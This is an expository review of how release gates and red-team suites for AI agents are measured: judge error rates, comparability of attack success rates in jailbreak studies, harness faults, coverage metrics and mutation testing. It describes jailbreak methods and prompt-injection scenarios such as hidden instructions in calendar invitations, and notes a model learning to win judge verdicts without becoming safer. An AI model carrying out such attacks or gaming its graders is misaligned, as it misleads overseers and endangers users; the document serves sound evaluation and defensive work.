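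Tests differ in how much of the variation comes from repeated runs and how much from differences between questions. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the publication, compares two sets of tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%, one with questions about simple tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent from run to run on the table questions, but their results varied more from one table question to another. A tester with a suite like the table questions would do better to write more questions, while repeated runs help more on a suite like the logic questions.

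Keller and colleagues estimated these components with generalized linear mixed models, a kind of regression that gives every question its own difficulty. They applied the method to 22 models on three benchmarks. It gave more precise estimates of generalized accuracy than simple averaging, though it relies on more assumptions. Some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population of questions, so a release decision can depend on which of the two rates the developer uses.

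For a regression suite built from past failures, the fixed set of tests may be all that matters, since the developer wants to know whether those particular bugs have come back. A fixed set usually isn't enough for an attack suite, because attackers won't limit themselves to the developer's prompts. Bhardwaj's method repeats one scenario many times, so its guarantee covers that scenario but provides little evidence about others.

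### The objection that it costs too much

Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent on a leading model can cost $5 to $15 a run. At that price, 214 runs of a new version cost $1,070 to $3,210 per scenario, even if the team already has results for the old version, and few teams will pay that on every merge.

Large drops take far fewer runs to detect than small ones, because halving δ roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured how much agents' benchmark scores vary between repeated runs and found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point change with 80% power takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point change takes 36. A 10-point change may show up in a single run. These figures apply to scores on a fixed benchmark, and detecting the same changes across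 a wider population of tasks would take more runs.

Sequential methods help most when the answer is clear-cut. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a gate that checks whether a software tool offered to an agent has been replaced by a different one. The sequential version of the gate rejected bad replacements after 12.5 probes on average, while a version with a fixed number of probes needed 64 to stop accepting them. The sequential version also accepted 76 of 77 genuine tools within 128 probes. The result for the other tool was inconclusive because only seven probes existed for it. *CELEUS* (2026) applies the same idea to measuring a language model, stopping once the confidence interval is narrow enough for the purpose.

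Better statistics are unlikely to make up for a shortage of test cases. *AGO AI Quality Gate* reports a company's simulation of its own statistical gate alongside a simple rule that promotes a new version if its observed pass rate is no more than 3 points below the old version's. The statistical gate estimates the probability that the true drop exceeds 3 points. It sends the version to review if that probability reaches 40%, and blocks it at 80%. The company ran each setting 1,000 times, with new versions that were 5 points worse than the old one, unchanged or 5 points better. The table gives the results for the worse and the unchanged versions.

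| Cases | Worse versions promoted, simple rule | Worse versions promoted, statistical gate | Unchanged versions held back, simple rule | Unchanged versions held back, statistical gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 40.3% | 48.6% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 39.3% |
| 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 23.4% | 30.0% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 17.9% | 23.8% |

The statistical gate promotes fewer of the worse versions than the simple rule at every suite size, though with 200 cases it still promotes more than a fifth of them. It also holds back more unchanged versions, by a similar margin, and promotes slightly fewer improved ones (71.5% against 76.7% with 20 cases, and 99.4% against 99.8% with 200). Most of its advantage seems to come from being stricter. When the company raised the review line from 40% to 50%, the gate promoted between 29.8% and 43.9% of the worse versions, so it did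 no better than the simple rule. The gate adds a visible setting for trading off the risk of promoting a worse version against the risk of holding back one that is no worse.

The better answer to the cost objection is to run cheap sequential checks on everyday changes and use a larger fixed sample for releases, as Bhardwaj recommends. This is sensible if the team doesn't treat an inconclusive everyday check as a pass.

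### The objection that attackers don't sample at random

Textbook statistics assumes that test cases are drawn at random. But an attacker, whether a human or a model, chooses each attempt based on the response to the previous one. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which proposes a Bayesian rule for ending an evaluation once the estimate is precise enough, warns that choosing items adaptively may invalidate the rule's stopping decisions.

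*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-processes, which let an auditor choose each attack based on earlier results and stop at any time without raising the false-alarm rate above a set limit, here 5%. An e-process works like a gambler's account. Suppose a developer claims that the target resists at least 95% of the time, whatever the auditor tries. The auditor starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim. Each successful attack triples the account (0.15 ÷ 0.05), and each resisted attack multiplies it by 0.895 (0.85 ÷ 0.95). If the claim is true, these bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the account ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore reject the claim if the account reaches 20, and three successful attacks at the start would bring it to 27.

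That guarantee protects the developer from a false accusation, but users may still be exposed to flaws the auditor didn't find. If the account never reaches 20, the target may be robust, or the auditor may have tried the wrong attacks.

An average can also hide whether a successful attack will work again, which is what an attacker cares about most. Two targets can both resist 98% of attacks in testing even though one fails on the same 2% of attacks every time and the other fails on any attack 2% of the time. A single run of the suite can't distinguish them, but an attacker who finds a prompt that breaks the first target can reuse it or publish it. Running each case repeatedly would reveal the difference, as would following up every successful attack with close variants. Both methods are compatible with a statistical test, but they require looking at more than the overall pass rate. Bhardwaj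 lists deliberate manipulation among the settings that the experiments didn't cover, so how this gate would perform on an attack suite is still unknown.

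## The case for validating the measurement before using it

A scoring fault recorded failures as successes in Chen's 4,320 agent runs, so the recorded success rate was 94.3% when the corrected rate was 65.5%. The recorded rate would have passed both gates described so far. It clears a fixed threshold of 90%, and its 95% Wilson interval, which treats the runs as independent, extends from 93.5% to 94.9%, so the three-verdict rule in *AgentAssay* also returns PASS. Running ten times as many tests would have narrowed the interval without correcting the scoring fault.

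Social scientists distinguish a measurement's reliability (whether repeating it gives the same result) from its validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to measure). A confidence interval addresses the reliability of a test score, while anyone who applies a pass threshold assumes that the score is valid. On the measurement view, the developer has to show that the score is valid before the interval or the threshold is useful.

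### When two attack success rates are comparable

A gate that checks a new version against a baseline usually compares two attack success rates. In a 2025 NeurIPS position paper, Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two rates to estimate quantities that are worth comparing. A medical trial that compared three-year survival on the old drug with two-year survival on the new one would fail this condition however many patients it enrolled. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to estimate its quantity accurately.

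For two versions of a target, four things have to match:

- The goal and the definition of success. If last month's judge counted any answer to a harmful request and this month's counts only answers that a criminal could use, the two rates measure different things.
- The prompts. They should represent the same population of attacks, and answering them should actually be harmful.
- The number of attempts at each goal, and whether one success among them is enough.
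- The judge's error rates on each version's responses. Using the same judge for both versions doesn't guarantee this.

Repeating the same procedure doesn't guarantee comparable results, and it isn't always necessary. If the developer has trained the new version of a model on the benchmark's prompts, the same test will partly measure memorization. In Canada, a test for toxic speech needs different prompts in English and French, but the results can still be comparable if both tests use the same definition of toxic speech.

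### One attempt against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a study by Huang and colleagues that compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a request, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 31%. Huang and colleagues' own method, which varies settings such as temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words), had an ASR of 89%.

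The first method got one response to each request. The second got eight responses to each request under each of 49 settings, for a total of 392, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. If a request has a 1% chance of working on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 392 attempts works is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

| Attempts at each request | Chance of at least one success |
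|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 392 | 98.1% |

This target would therefore pass a gate that allows an ASR of up to 5% if the suite made one attempt per request, but fail if the suite made ten. Both figures are correct, but a developer who compares them will see a change in safety that hasn't happened. Gray Swan's figures for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol avoid this problem because both are for 15 attempts per scenario.

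The table assumes that every request has the same 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt. If the successes all came from one request in a hundred, the ASR would still be 1% after 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues showed how much the distribution of successes matters by sampling 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under every setting. On the 13B model, the single-attempt ASR stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. The ASR over 49 attempts rose with temperature because the successes were spread over more requests. On the smaller 7B model, the single-attempt ASR rose more noticeably. A developer who changes the default temperature between versions could therefore change one of these rates but not the other.

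The same problem affects a larger study, in which Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They gave each method about 50 attempts but tried the unmodified requests only once for the baseline. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the unmodified requests 50 times at a high temperature, the ASR on Llama 2 7B Chat was 83%. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on that model, and many of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so this comparison doesn't meet the conditions either, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge. The result still makes it doubtful that the more elaborate methods achieved much more than repetition would have.

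### Harmless prompts and uneven judges

Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, including one that asks for tips on using adult dating apps. For the ten prompts about political activities, they reported an attack success rate above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues consider one of those ten a clear violation of OpenAI's policy if the model complies, seven borderline and two no violation. These classifications are their own reading of the policy, but they published a reason for each. If a release gate used prompts like these, a model version would lose marks for answering legitimate questions.

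Equal thresholds for different categories do not mean equal strictness, because developers seldom calibrate the difficulty of the prompts. If the prompts about adult content are easy to resist and those about hate speech are hard, a 95% threshold could be lenient for the first category and severe for the second.

The judge's errors enter the ASR through two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge labels successful, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it labels successful. On average,

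measured ASR = TPR × true ASR + FPR × (1 − true ASR).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two targets that both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, but its true positive and false positive rates are 76% and 16% on the first target and 90% and 30% on the second. The measured ASRs are therefore 46% and 60%. A developer who had checked only the judge's overall accuracy would wrongly conclude that the second target was less safe.

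Details of the test run that have no bearing on safety can also affect the result. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a verdict should not depend on "content-free" state, such as the hash seed (a number that can change the order in which a program handles data), the order in which the harness lists the tools, or the server that runs the model. If it does, the developer needs to show that a difference between versions is larger than any these details could cause.

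Chouldechova and colleagues don't count how many published comparisons fail their conditions. Their claim that such comparisons "often" mislead rests on selected examples, several of which use Llama 2 models from 2023. A developer can still check a release gate against the conditions, however common the failures are. The check has to come early because developers can rarely correct an attack success rate afterwards unless they have logged every attempt and response.

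### Putting the harness under test

Chen applies ordinary software testing to the harness, and in particular to the judge. Chen plants faults in the judge, not the target, and sees whether a set of eight checks notices them. Five of the checks are invariants, properties that should hold whatever the task:

1. Calling the judge doesn't change the state it is grading.
2. Calling it twice on the same finished run gives the same verdict and leaves the same state.
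3. The verdict doesn't depend on the order in which the harness scores the runs.
4. If the judge crashes partway, it restores the state and reports the error.
5. After the session ends, the state stays as the agent left it, with no further actions added to the record.

The other three are known-answer controls, which feed the judge runs whose correct verdict is obvious:

1. A run that accomplishes nothing must fail, and so must one in which the agent says the right words without making the required changes.
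2. The reference solution must pass.
3. A run that uses an accepted alternative spelling of a required output must pass.

Chen needed both invariants and controls to detect the seven classes of fault. A judge that gives wrong verdicts can still satisfy every invariant if it leaves the state alone, and controls can miss a judge that corrupts the state but gives the right verdict.

| Fault planted in the judge | What detected it |
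|---|---|
| Changes the state and never restores it | Invariants and controls |
| Restores the state only if no error occurs | Invariants and controls |
| Restores the state but not the list of actions | Invariants |
| Gives verdicts that depend on earlier runs | The scoring-order invariant |
| Passes every run | The do-nothing control |
| Ignores the database | The do-nothing control |
| Demands an exact match with the expected text | The alternative-spelling control |

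Chen wrote 21 faulty judges in these classes and tested them in three domains: the retail and airline parts of the τ-bench benchmark, which share their scoring code, and a synthetic domain built for the purpose. Of the 63 combinations of judge and domain, 57 behaved measurably differently from a correct judge, and the checks detected 54 of those. All three misses came from one judge that hid its own crashes in every domain, so the invariant about crashes was recorded as not applicable. The checks raised no false alarms on the repaired judge. This is a good result, but Chen invented all the faults and points out that 54 of 57 is not a detection rate for unknown ones.

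### What the correction changed

The 94.3% was only partly τ-bench's fault. As an unsafe side effect, the benchmark left the database holding the reference solution, but the labels came out wrong only because Chen's own harness then took a second reading. The audit therefore gives no reason to think that scores from the benchmark's own runner are inflated, and Chen does not claim they are.

Chen couldn't repeat the runs, because the provider offers neither a fixed random seed nor permanent model versions. Instead, Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions against a clean database. All 33,402 responses from the tools matched the originals character for character, which is strong evidence that the replay was faithful. The number of runs that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883. 1,244 runs changed from success to failure, and none changed the other way.

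| Agent | Recorded success | Corrected success | Failed runs recorded as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 94% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 91% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 70% |

The last column follows from Chen's published figures. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third, though its recorded lead of 0.28 points was well within the range of chance. The new leader, Qwen3.7-Plus, is 1.2 points ahead of Qwen3.8-Max, which is also within the range of chance. Its 8.8-point lead over DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is less likely to be due to chance, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 15.6. Anyone choosing between those two on the recorded scores would have had no reason to prefer Qwen3.7-Plus, the better model.

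The method did not transfer to a second benchmark, AppWorld. The checks need the expected final state of the database to confirm that a reference solution passes, and an outside harness can't reconstruct that state from AppWorld's logs. Chen therefore reports no detection rate for AppWorld. The audit is also less useful for a suite whose judge grades only text, since five of the eight checks concern the state of an environment.

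An attack suite for the email assistant could have a similar fault with the opposite effect. If the harness restored the mailbox before the judge checked for forwarded mail, the judge would find none and record every attack as resisted. Chen recommends two checks that would catch most mistakes of this kind: scoring the same finished run twice, and confirming that the session's final state is still there when the judge reads it. Neither needs a model call or a human reviewer, so a developer could run both whenever the harness changes.

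### Controls in other test suites

Known-answer controls are so simple that omitting them is hard to excuse. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of one benchmark's airline tasks. Running a do-nothing agent once on each task would have exposed this flaw. Checking that several judges agreed would not have, because judges can agree on the results of a badly designed task.

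*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a test kit for coding agents. Before any agent attempted the tasks, the developers graded each one twice, once with the reference fix and once with no fix. The reference fix passed all 580 tasks. With no fix, one task still passed, and the developers removed it. The kit's documentation notes that these controls test only the grader, so they would miss a difference in the agent's environment, such as the wrong version of Python.

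Harder controls target the mistakes a judge is likely to make. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) takes code with a security flaw and pastes in the whole fix as comments. The program still has the flaw, so it must fail, and a test that passes it is only matching text. At least one existing test suite had this fault and passed code after someone added a single comment line.

One way to check an attack suite is to run it against two scripted targets, one that obeys every malicious instruction and one that ignores them all. The attack success rate (ASR) should be near 100% for the first and near 0% for the second. If it isn't, either the attacks aren't reaching the target or the judge is scoring responses incorrectly. A suite that passes this check could still contain only outdated attacks, because a target that obeys everything will obey those too.

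### The reply that a consistent measurement is enough

Controls take minutes, but full validation takes much longer. The developer has to define success precisely, review the prompts, and have people label enough responses to estimate the judge's errors separately for each version. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a proof that if the judge is no more accurate than the systems it judges, statistically correcting for its bias can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. A team that releases every week may reasonably answer that it only needs to know whether this week's version is worse than last week's, not the true ASR, and that a test with consistent flaws could be enough to detect that.

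A flawed test can rank models correctly and still give scores that are unsafe to compare with a fixed threshold. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the ranking of image-recognition models on ImageNet reappeared on a deliberately different dataset full of noisy web data, even though accuracy scores don't carry over from one dataset to another. In *Benchmark Factory*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) found something similar with coding benchmarks built from Meta's own code. One of several graders they deliberately broke read only the agent's account of its work, not the code, yet it still put all five pairs of models in the expected order. But it passed 90% to 96% of the work, compared with 64% to 73% for the real grader, so every model would have met almost any fixed threshold. Scores can also shift when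 one sound grader replaces another. On two related benchmarks, a grader from another model family ranked the agents identically but scored them about 11.5 points higher.

The formula for the measured ASR shows what the reply depends on. It can be rewritten as

measured ASR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true ASR.

If the judge has the same TPR and FPR for both versions, the constant FPR term cancels when the developer subtracts one measured ASR from the other. The measured change is then the true change multiplied by TPR − FPR, so it has the right sign as long as the judge is better than chance. Suppose the old version has a true ASR of 2%, the new one has 6%, and the judge starts with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%.

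| Version | True ASR | TPR | FPR | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2% | 80% | 10% | 11.4% |
| New, same judge errors | 6% | 80% | 10% | 14.2% |
| New, fewer false positives | 6% | 80% | 5% | 9.5% |

In the second row, the flawed judge correctly rates the new version as worse, but it needs more cases to detect the change. With the settings used earlier (a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss), it needs about 2,400 cases per version, while a perfect judge would need about 410.

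In the third row, the new version refuses in plainer language, so the unchanged judge is more accurate and mistakes fewer refusals for successful attacks. The true ASR has tripled, but the measured ASR has fallen, so the gate shows an improvement.

A judge's accuracy can change when the target model is updated because the new version produces different responses for it to assess, as *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) points out. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook a harmless behaviour of Claude 2.1 for compliance but rarely did so with other models. The risk of misjudgement is greater if the developer has used the judge's verdicts to improve the target, since the new version may have learned to get favourable verdicts without becoming safer.

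Chen's audit is a useful test of the reply because the scoring fault was the same on every run. But the share of failed runs recorded as successes still ranged from 70% to 94%, depending on the agent. Across the four agents, the faulty scoring passed every successful run and 83% of the failed ones. Even if those rates had been the same for every agent, a real drop of 10 percentage points in the success rate would have appeared as a drop of 1.7 points.

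*Position* (2025), a paper that argues against testing AI systems with exams written for humans, notes that rankings hold up only among models trained on the same data. Developers often change the training data between versions, so evidence that rankings are stable may not apply to a comparison between versions. A correct comparison also doesn't prove that the errors are stable. In one test in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), a judge underestimated two models by about the same amount, so the estimated difference between them was almost exactly right by luck.

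The reply is therefore strongest for small changes that don't alter the target's style of response, such as a bug fix in one tool, and weakest for a new base model or a new way of refusing. Major releases often include both. In those cases, the developer should label a sample of responses from each version by hand before relying on the comparison. The sample should include attacks that the judge recorded as resisted, because any successful attacks it missed will be among them.

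## Whether high coverage means a strong test suite

Even if a judge labels every response correctly, a suite can miss a serious weakness because none of its cases trigger it. Developers often try to rule this out with a coverage figure, but "100% coverage" can refer to several different lists, and a suite can fully cover any of them and still be weak.

| What is on the list | What 100% means | What the suite can still miss |
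|---|---|---|
| Attack categories | Every category has at least one case | Weaknesses that few prompts in a category trigger, and categories nobody listed |
| Planned cases | Every planned case ran and received a score | Anything the plan left out |
| Tools and decision paths | The agent used every tool, or followed every known sequence of actions, at least once | Harmful uses of a tool that the agent used harmlessly in the tests |
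| Internal activations | The prompts activated every neuron, or every chosen pattern, inside the model | Failures that involve only neurons or patterns the suite has already activated |

A test suite can have high coverage by one measure and low coverage by another. If browser crashes remove half the planned cases, category coverage is still 100% as long as at least one case in each category gets a score. Tool coverage can also reach 100% before the developer has run any attacks, because an agent may use all its tools while answering ten harmless requests.

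### How many cases a category needs

Suppose the developer of an email assistant lists ten attack categories and writes one case for each, which gives 100% category coverage. The assistant has a weakness in one category, instructions hidden in calendar invitations, and 5% of the prompts in that category trigger it. The single case will miss the weakness 95% of the time. With *n* independent cases, the chance of missing it is 0.95ⁿ, so a 95% chance of catching it requires

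n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4, or 59 cases.

| Share of prompts that trigger the weakness | Chance that one case misses it | Cases needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 80% | 14 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 299 |

(The three-verdict rule in *AgentAssay* needs 73 straight passes to clear a 95% threshold, not 59, because its two-sided interval allows only about a 2.5% chance of error on that side.)

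The developer would need 590 cases to have the same chance of catching such a weakness in each of the ten categories. Category coverage would be 100% with either 10 cases or 590.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Fifty-nine rewordings of one calendar invitation may succeed or fail together, in which case they provide little more evidence than one. A fixed list of attacks also generally understates what attackers can achieve when they adapt to the target's responses.

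### What happened with code coverage and neuron coverage

Programmers have argued for decades about a similar measure, code coverage, which is the share of a program's statements or branches that its tests execute. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) found a moderate to high correlation between coverage and effectiveness when they ignored suite size. Once they controlled for size, the correlation was typically low to moderate. Large suites tend to cover more code and find more bugs, so ignoring size makes coverage look more useful than it is. A 2021 summary of the paper on the site *It Will Never Work in Theory* concludes that the number of tests has most of the predictive value. The study also found that stricter kinds of code coverage didn't predict effectiveness any better.

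Another study at the same conference, *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), was more favorable to coverage. It points out that developers seldom compare several suites for one program and usually want to know whether the one suite they have is any good. Across a large set of open-source projects, the share of statements executed predicted how many artificial faults a suite would detect better than the other coverage measures did.

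The two findings are compatible. *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage for Measuring Test Suite Effectiveness?* (2015), a response to Inozemtseva and Holmes, notes that their study also found a strong relation between raw coverage and the share of artificial faults detected. The relation largely disappeared among suites of equal size. A release manager with one suite can therefore learn something from its coverage, but less if the team wrote the fewest tests needed to reach a coverage target.

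Holmes, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) later proposed a way to estimate the probability that a suite detects a given fault if it meets every goal on a coverage list. Coverage is a good guide only when that probability is high. In the calendar example, the goal is one case per category, and a suite that meets it has a 5% chance of finding the weakness.

Researchers then applied the idea to neural networks by measuring neuron coverage, the share of a network's artificial neurons that the test inputs activate. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) modified existing attack algorithms to generate inputs with higher neuron coverage. The resulting suites detected fewer defects, contained less natural-looking inputs, and skewed the network's predictions towards some answers.

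*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offered an explanation for why earlier results had seemed more promising. The methods that raised coverage also searched for inputs that fool the network, and that search probably found the faults.

More elaborate measures have flaws too. In *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) found that a leading measure based on the distribution of activity in each layer violates two basic principles of coverage, that adding a test should never lower the score and that the order of the tests shouldn't matter.

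### Coverage of safety-related representations

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, start from the observation that most activity inside a language model has nothing to do with safety. Their method, published in February 2026, tries to measure only the part that does. It has three steps:

1. The developer gives the model a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts and records its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer. Principal component analysis then finds the 64 directions along which these hidden states vary most.
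2. The software calculates how far each prompt in the test suite lies along each direction. For prompt *x* and direction *j*, the score is fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ₀), where *h(x)* is the prompt's hidden state, *μ₀* is the average over the calibration set and *vⱼ* is the direction.
3. Six criteria turn these scores into coverage figures.

Three of the criteria treat each direction separately. They measure the share of directions that at least one prompt activates strongly, the share that rank among some prompt's two strongest, and the share of intensity levels that the prompts reach. The other three measure combinations of directions. For two of these, the software sorts the calibration prompts into 32 clusters, then counts the clusters that the suite reaches and the clusters that contain a test prompt far from their centre. The last counts the pairs of directions that are active together.

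Wei and colleagues tested whether worthless additions would raise coverage. They started with a suite of harmful prompts and, in each test, added the same number of prompts, all of one kind. The table gives the average change in coverage for three open models with about 7 billion parameters each, on two collections of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron measures, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron measures, ORBench |
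|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | +0.76% | +21.56% | +2.68% | +43.26% |
| Rewordings of prompts already in the suite | +1.74% | +7.77% | +6.74% | +21.65% |
| Other harmful prompts | +5.82% | +8.75% | +11.02% | +7.90% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.67% | +9.60% | +17.89% | +12.89% |

RACC clearly succeeds at discounting harmless requests. A team could raise its neuron coverage by a fifth or more by padding the suite with ordinary questions, but this would barely change its RACC score. RACC is less effective at discounting rewordings. On ORBench, rewording old prompts raised RACC coverage about 60% as much as adding new ones.

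The evidence that RACC favours successful jailbreaks is weaker than Wei and colleagues suggest. In a further check on one model, Vicuna, they varied the settings of the three criteria that treat directions separately. They write that jailbreaks consistently raised coverage more than other harmful prompts, but in their SorryBench results, jailbreaks raised it less in eight of nine settings and by the same amount in the ninth.

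A prompt can also score highly on coverage without being an attack. In one example, the prompt that added the most to the coverage of pairs asked how the model protects user data from hackers. It touches on privacy, hacking and deception, but a model should answer it.

### Whether a more diverse suite finds more faults

Wei and colleagues also built suites of exactly 100 prompts that spanned 2, 5 or 10 types of risk. Average RACC coverage was 21.0% higher with five types and 52.2% higher with ten than with two, while the neuron measures hardly changed. Keeping the size fixed avoids the problem Inozemtseva and Holmes identified, where larger suites score higher on every measure.

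The experiment didn't count how many faults each suite found, so it shows that RACC responds to diversity but not whether diversity helps find faults. A simple calculation suggests it can. Suppose a target has one weakness, equally likely to be in any of the ten risk types, and 5% of the prompts of the affected type trigger it.

| Risk types in a 100-prompt suite | Prompts per type | Chance of finding the weakness if the suite includes its type | Overall chance of finding it |
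|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 92.3% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 64.2% | 32.1% |
| 10 | 10 | 40.1% | 40.1% |

The most diverse suite is the best choice for a developer who has no idea where the weakness is. It covers every risk type but still misses the weakness 60% of the time. A developer with good reason to worry about two particular types would do better with 50 prompts on each. Developers could also rank these three suites correctly by counting the risk types in each, so RACC would be more useful for prompts without category labels.

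Wei and colleagues tested more directly whether RACC helps find faults. They mixed successful and failed jailbreaks, with 70% failures, and selected batches by how much coverage each would add. After half the batches, the three RACC rankings had selected 110 to 115 successful attacks on average, against 89 for the neuron ranking. This is encouraging, but they don't report how a random order performed, and on Llama 2 one of the RACC rankings selected only 74 successful attacks, against 72 for the neuron ranking.

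RACC also depends heavily on its calibration set. When Wei and colleagues calibrated it on two risk types, coverage was about 25% lower for suites about two other types than for suites about the original two. They take this as evidence that RACC measures specific safety concepts. This dependence also means a suite full of new kinds of attack could score lower than one that repeats familiar kinds.

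Calculating the score requires access to the model's hidden states, which most outside testers don't have. Wei and colleagues tested models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and left open whether the method works on much larger ones.

### Five kinds of coverage for agents

A developer can measure an agent's coverage from the record of its actions, without looking inside the model. *AgentAssay* defines five dimensions.

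| Dimension | Definition |
|---|---|
| Tool | Tools the agent used ÷ tools available to it |
| Decision path | Distinct sequences of actions and tools observed ÷ estimated number of possible sequences |
| State space | 1 − e^(−*n*/λ), where *n* is the number of distinct states observed after simplification and λ is the number expected for this kind of agent |
| Boundary | Extreme parameter values tested ÷ all extreme values on a list, such as an empty field or a maximum length |
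| Model | Language models tested ÷ models the agent is meant to support |

The overall score is the geometric mean of the five figures, which is the fifth root of their product. If any figure is zero, the overall score is zero, so high tool coverage can't make up for a complete lack of boundary tests.

Tool coverage is the easiest coverage measure to interpret and to satisfy. Bhardwaj acknowledges that one trivial call counts as much as many varied ones. If the email assistant sends one greeting to a colleague during testing, its send tool is covered. The suite may still never have tried to trigger the dangerous behaviour, which is sending private mail to a stranger after reading a malicious message.

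For decision paths, the software has to estimate how many exist. It can use a method from ecology, where researchers estimate the number of species in an area from how many they have seen only once or twice:

estimated paths = d + f₁² ÷ 2f₂

Here *d* is the number of distinct paths observed, *f₁* the number seen once and *f₂* the number seen twice. Suppose the tests reveal 20 paths, with eight seen once and four seen twice. The estimated total is 20 + 64/8 = 28, so path coverage is 71%. If the next run reveals a new path, the estimate rises to 31.1 and coverage falls to 67%. This breaks the rule that adding a test should never lower coverage, but the drop is sensible because finding a new path suggests more remain.

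A bigger problem is that a team can raise the score by rerunning the same cases. Once every path it has found has appeared at least three times, *f₁* and *f₂* are both zero, so the natural estimate is that no other paths exist and coverage is 100%. But that estimate applies only to paths those cases can produce, and an attacker's message might lead the agent down a different one.

State-space coverage depends on λ, a number the developer has to choose. With 50 distinct states, coverage is 63% if λ is 50 and 86% if λ is 25. Bhardwaj concedes that setting λ requires the kind of test data the metric is supposed to assess.

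*AgentAssay* also claims that suites with higher coverage should find more faults, and says its experiments provide evidence for this. Those experiments report trials, response lengths, costs and delays, but do not compare coverage with faults found, so for now the claim is only a reasonable hypothesis.

### Using coverage to find omissions

A low coverage figure is more informative than a high one. If the tests have used only three of an agent's ten tools, the developer knows that the other seven are untested and can act on that without knowing how coverage correlates with fault detection. Inozemtseva and Holmes similarly recommended using code coverage to find under-tested parts of a program, but not as a target for the quality of its tests.

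*AgentAssay* includes a procedure that finds the coverage dimension furthest below its target and generates a test to raise it, for example by writing a request that needs an unused tool or by supplying an extreme value. The software can calculate coverage from stored records without running the agent again. A team could therefore list the tools and paths that appear in real use but not in its suite. This list would show what is missing better than a single overall percentage.

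None of this helps with items that aren't on the list. For those, the developer needs to look at past incidents, ask outside testers or try attacks that don't fit any existing category.

### Planting weaknesses to test the suite

A planted-weakness test checks whether the suite works more directly than coverage does, by running the suite on a copy of the target with a known fault. Software engineers call this mutation testing and call each altered copy a mutant. *AgentAssay* lists twelve ways to make a mutant.

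| Part of the agent | Changes |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Replace a key word with a synonym, reorder the instructions, add distracting text or delete an instruction |
| Tools | Remove a tool, reorder the tools or add misleading information to a tool's description |
| Model | Substitute a comparable model or an older, less capable one |
| Context | Cut the input short, add irrelevant documents or reorder the material |

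An agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so a single different result doesn't prove that the suite detected the change. Under *AgentAssay*'s rule, the suite detects a mutant if its statistical verdict changes, if the pass rate changes by a significant and sufficiently large amount, or if some other feature of the agent's behaviour changes significantly. The mutation score is

mutants detected ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

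An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no suite could detect it. Replacing "summarise" with "condense", for example, may not change the behaviour. Because nobody can identify every equivalent mutant with certainty, Bhardwaj suggests presuming a mutant is equivalent if a set number of trials shows no significant difference.

This rule can make a weak suite look stronger than it is. Suppose the developer plants 20 real faults and the suite detects 12, for a true score of 60%. If the suite is so weak that the developer presumes five of the eight missed faults are equivalent and excludes them, the score rises to 12 out of 15, or 80%. Bhardwaj acknowledges that such mistakes inflate the score.

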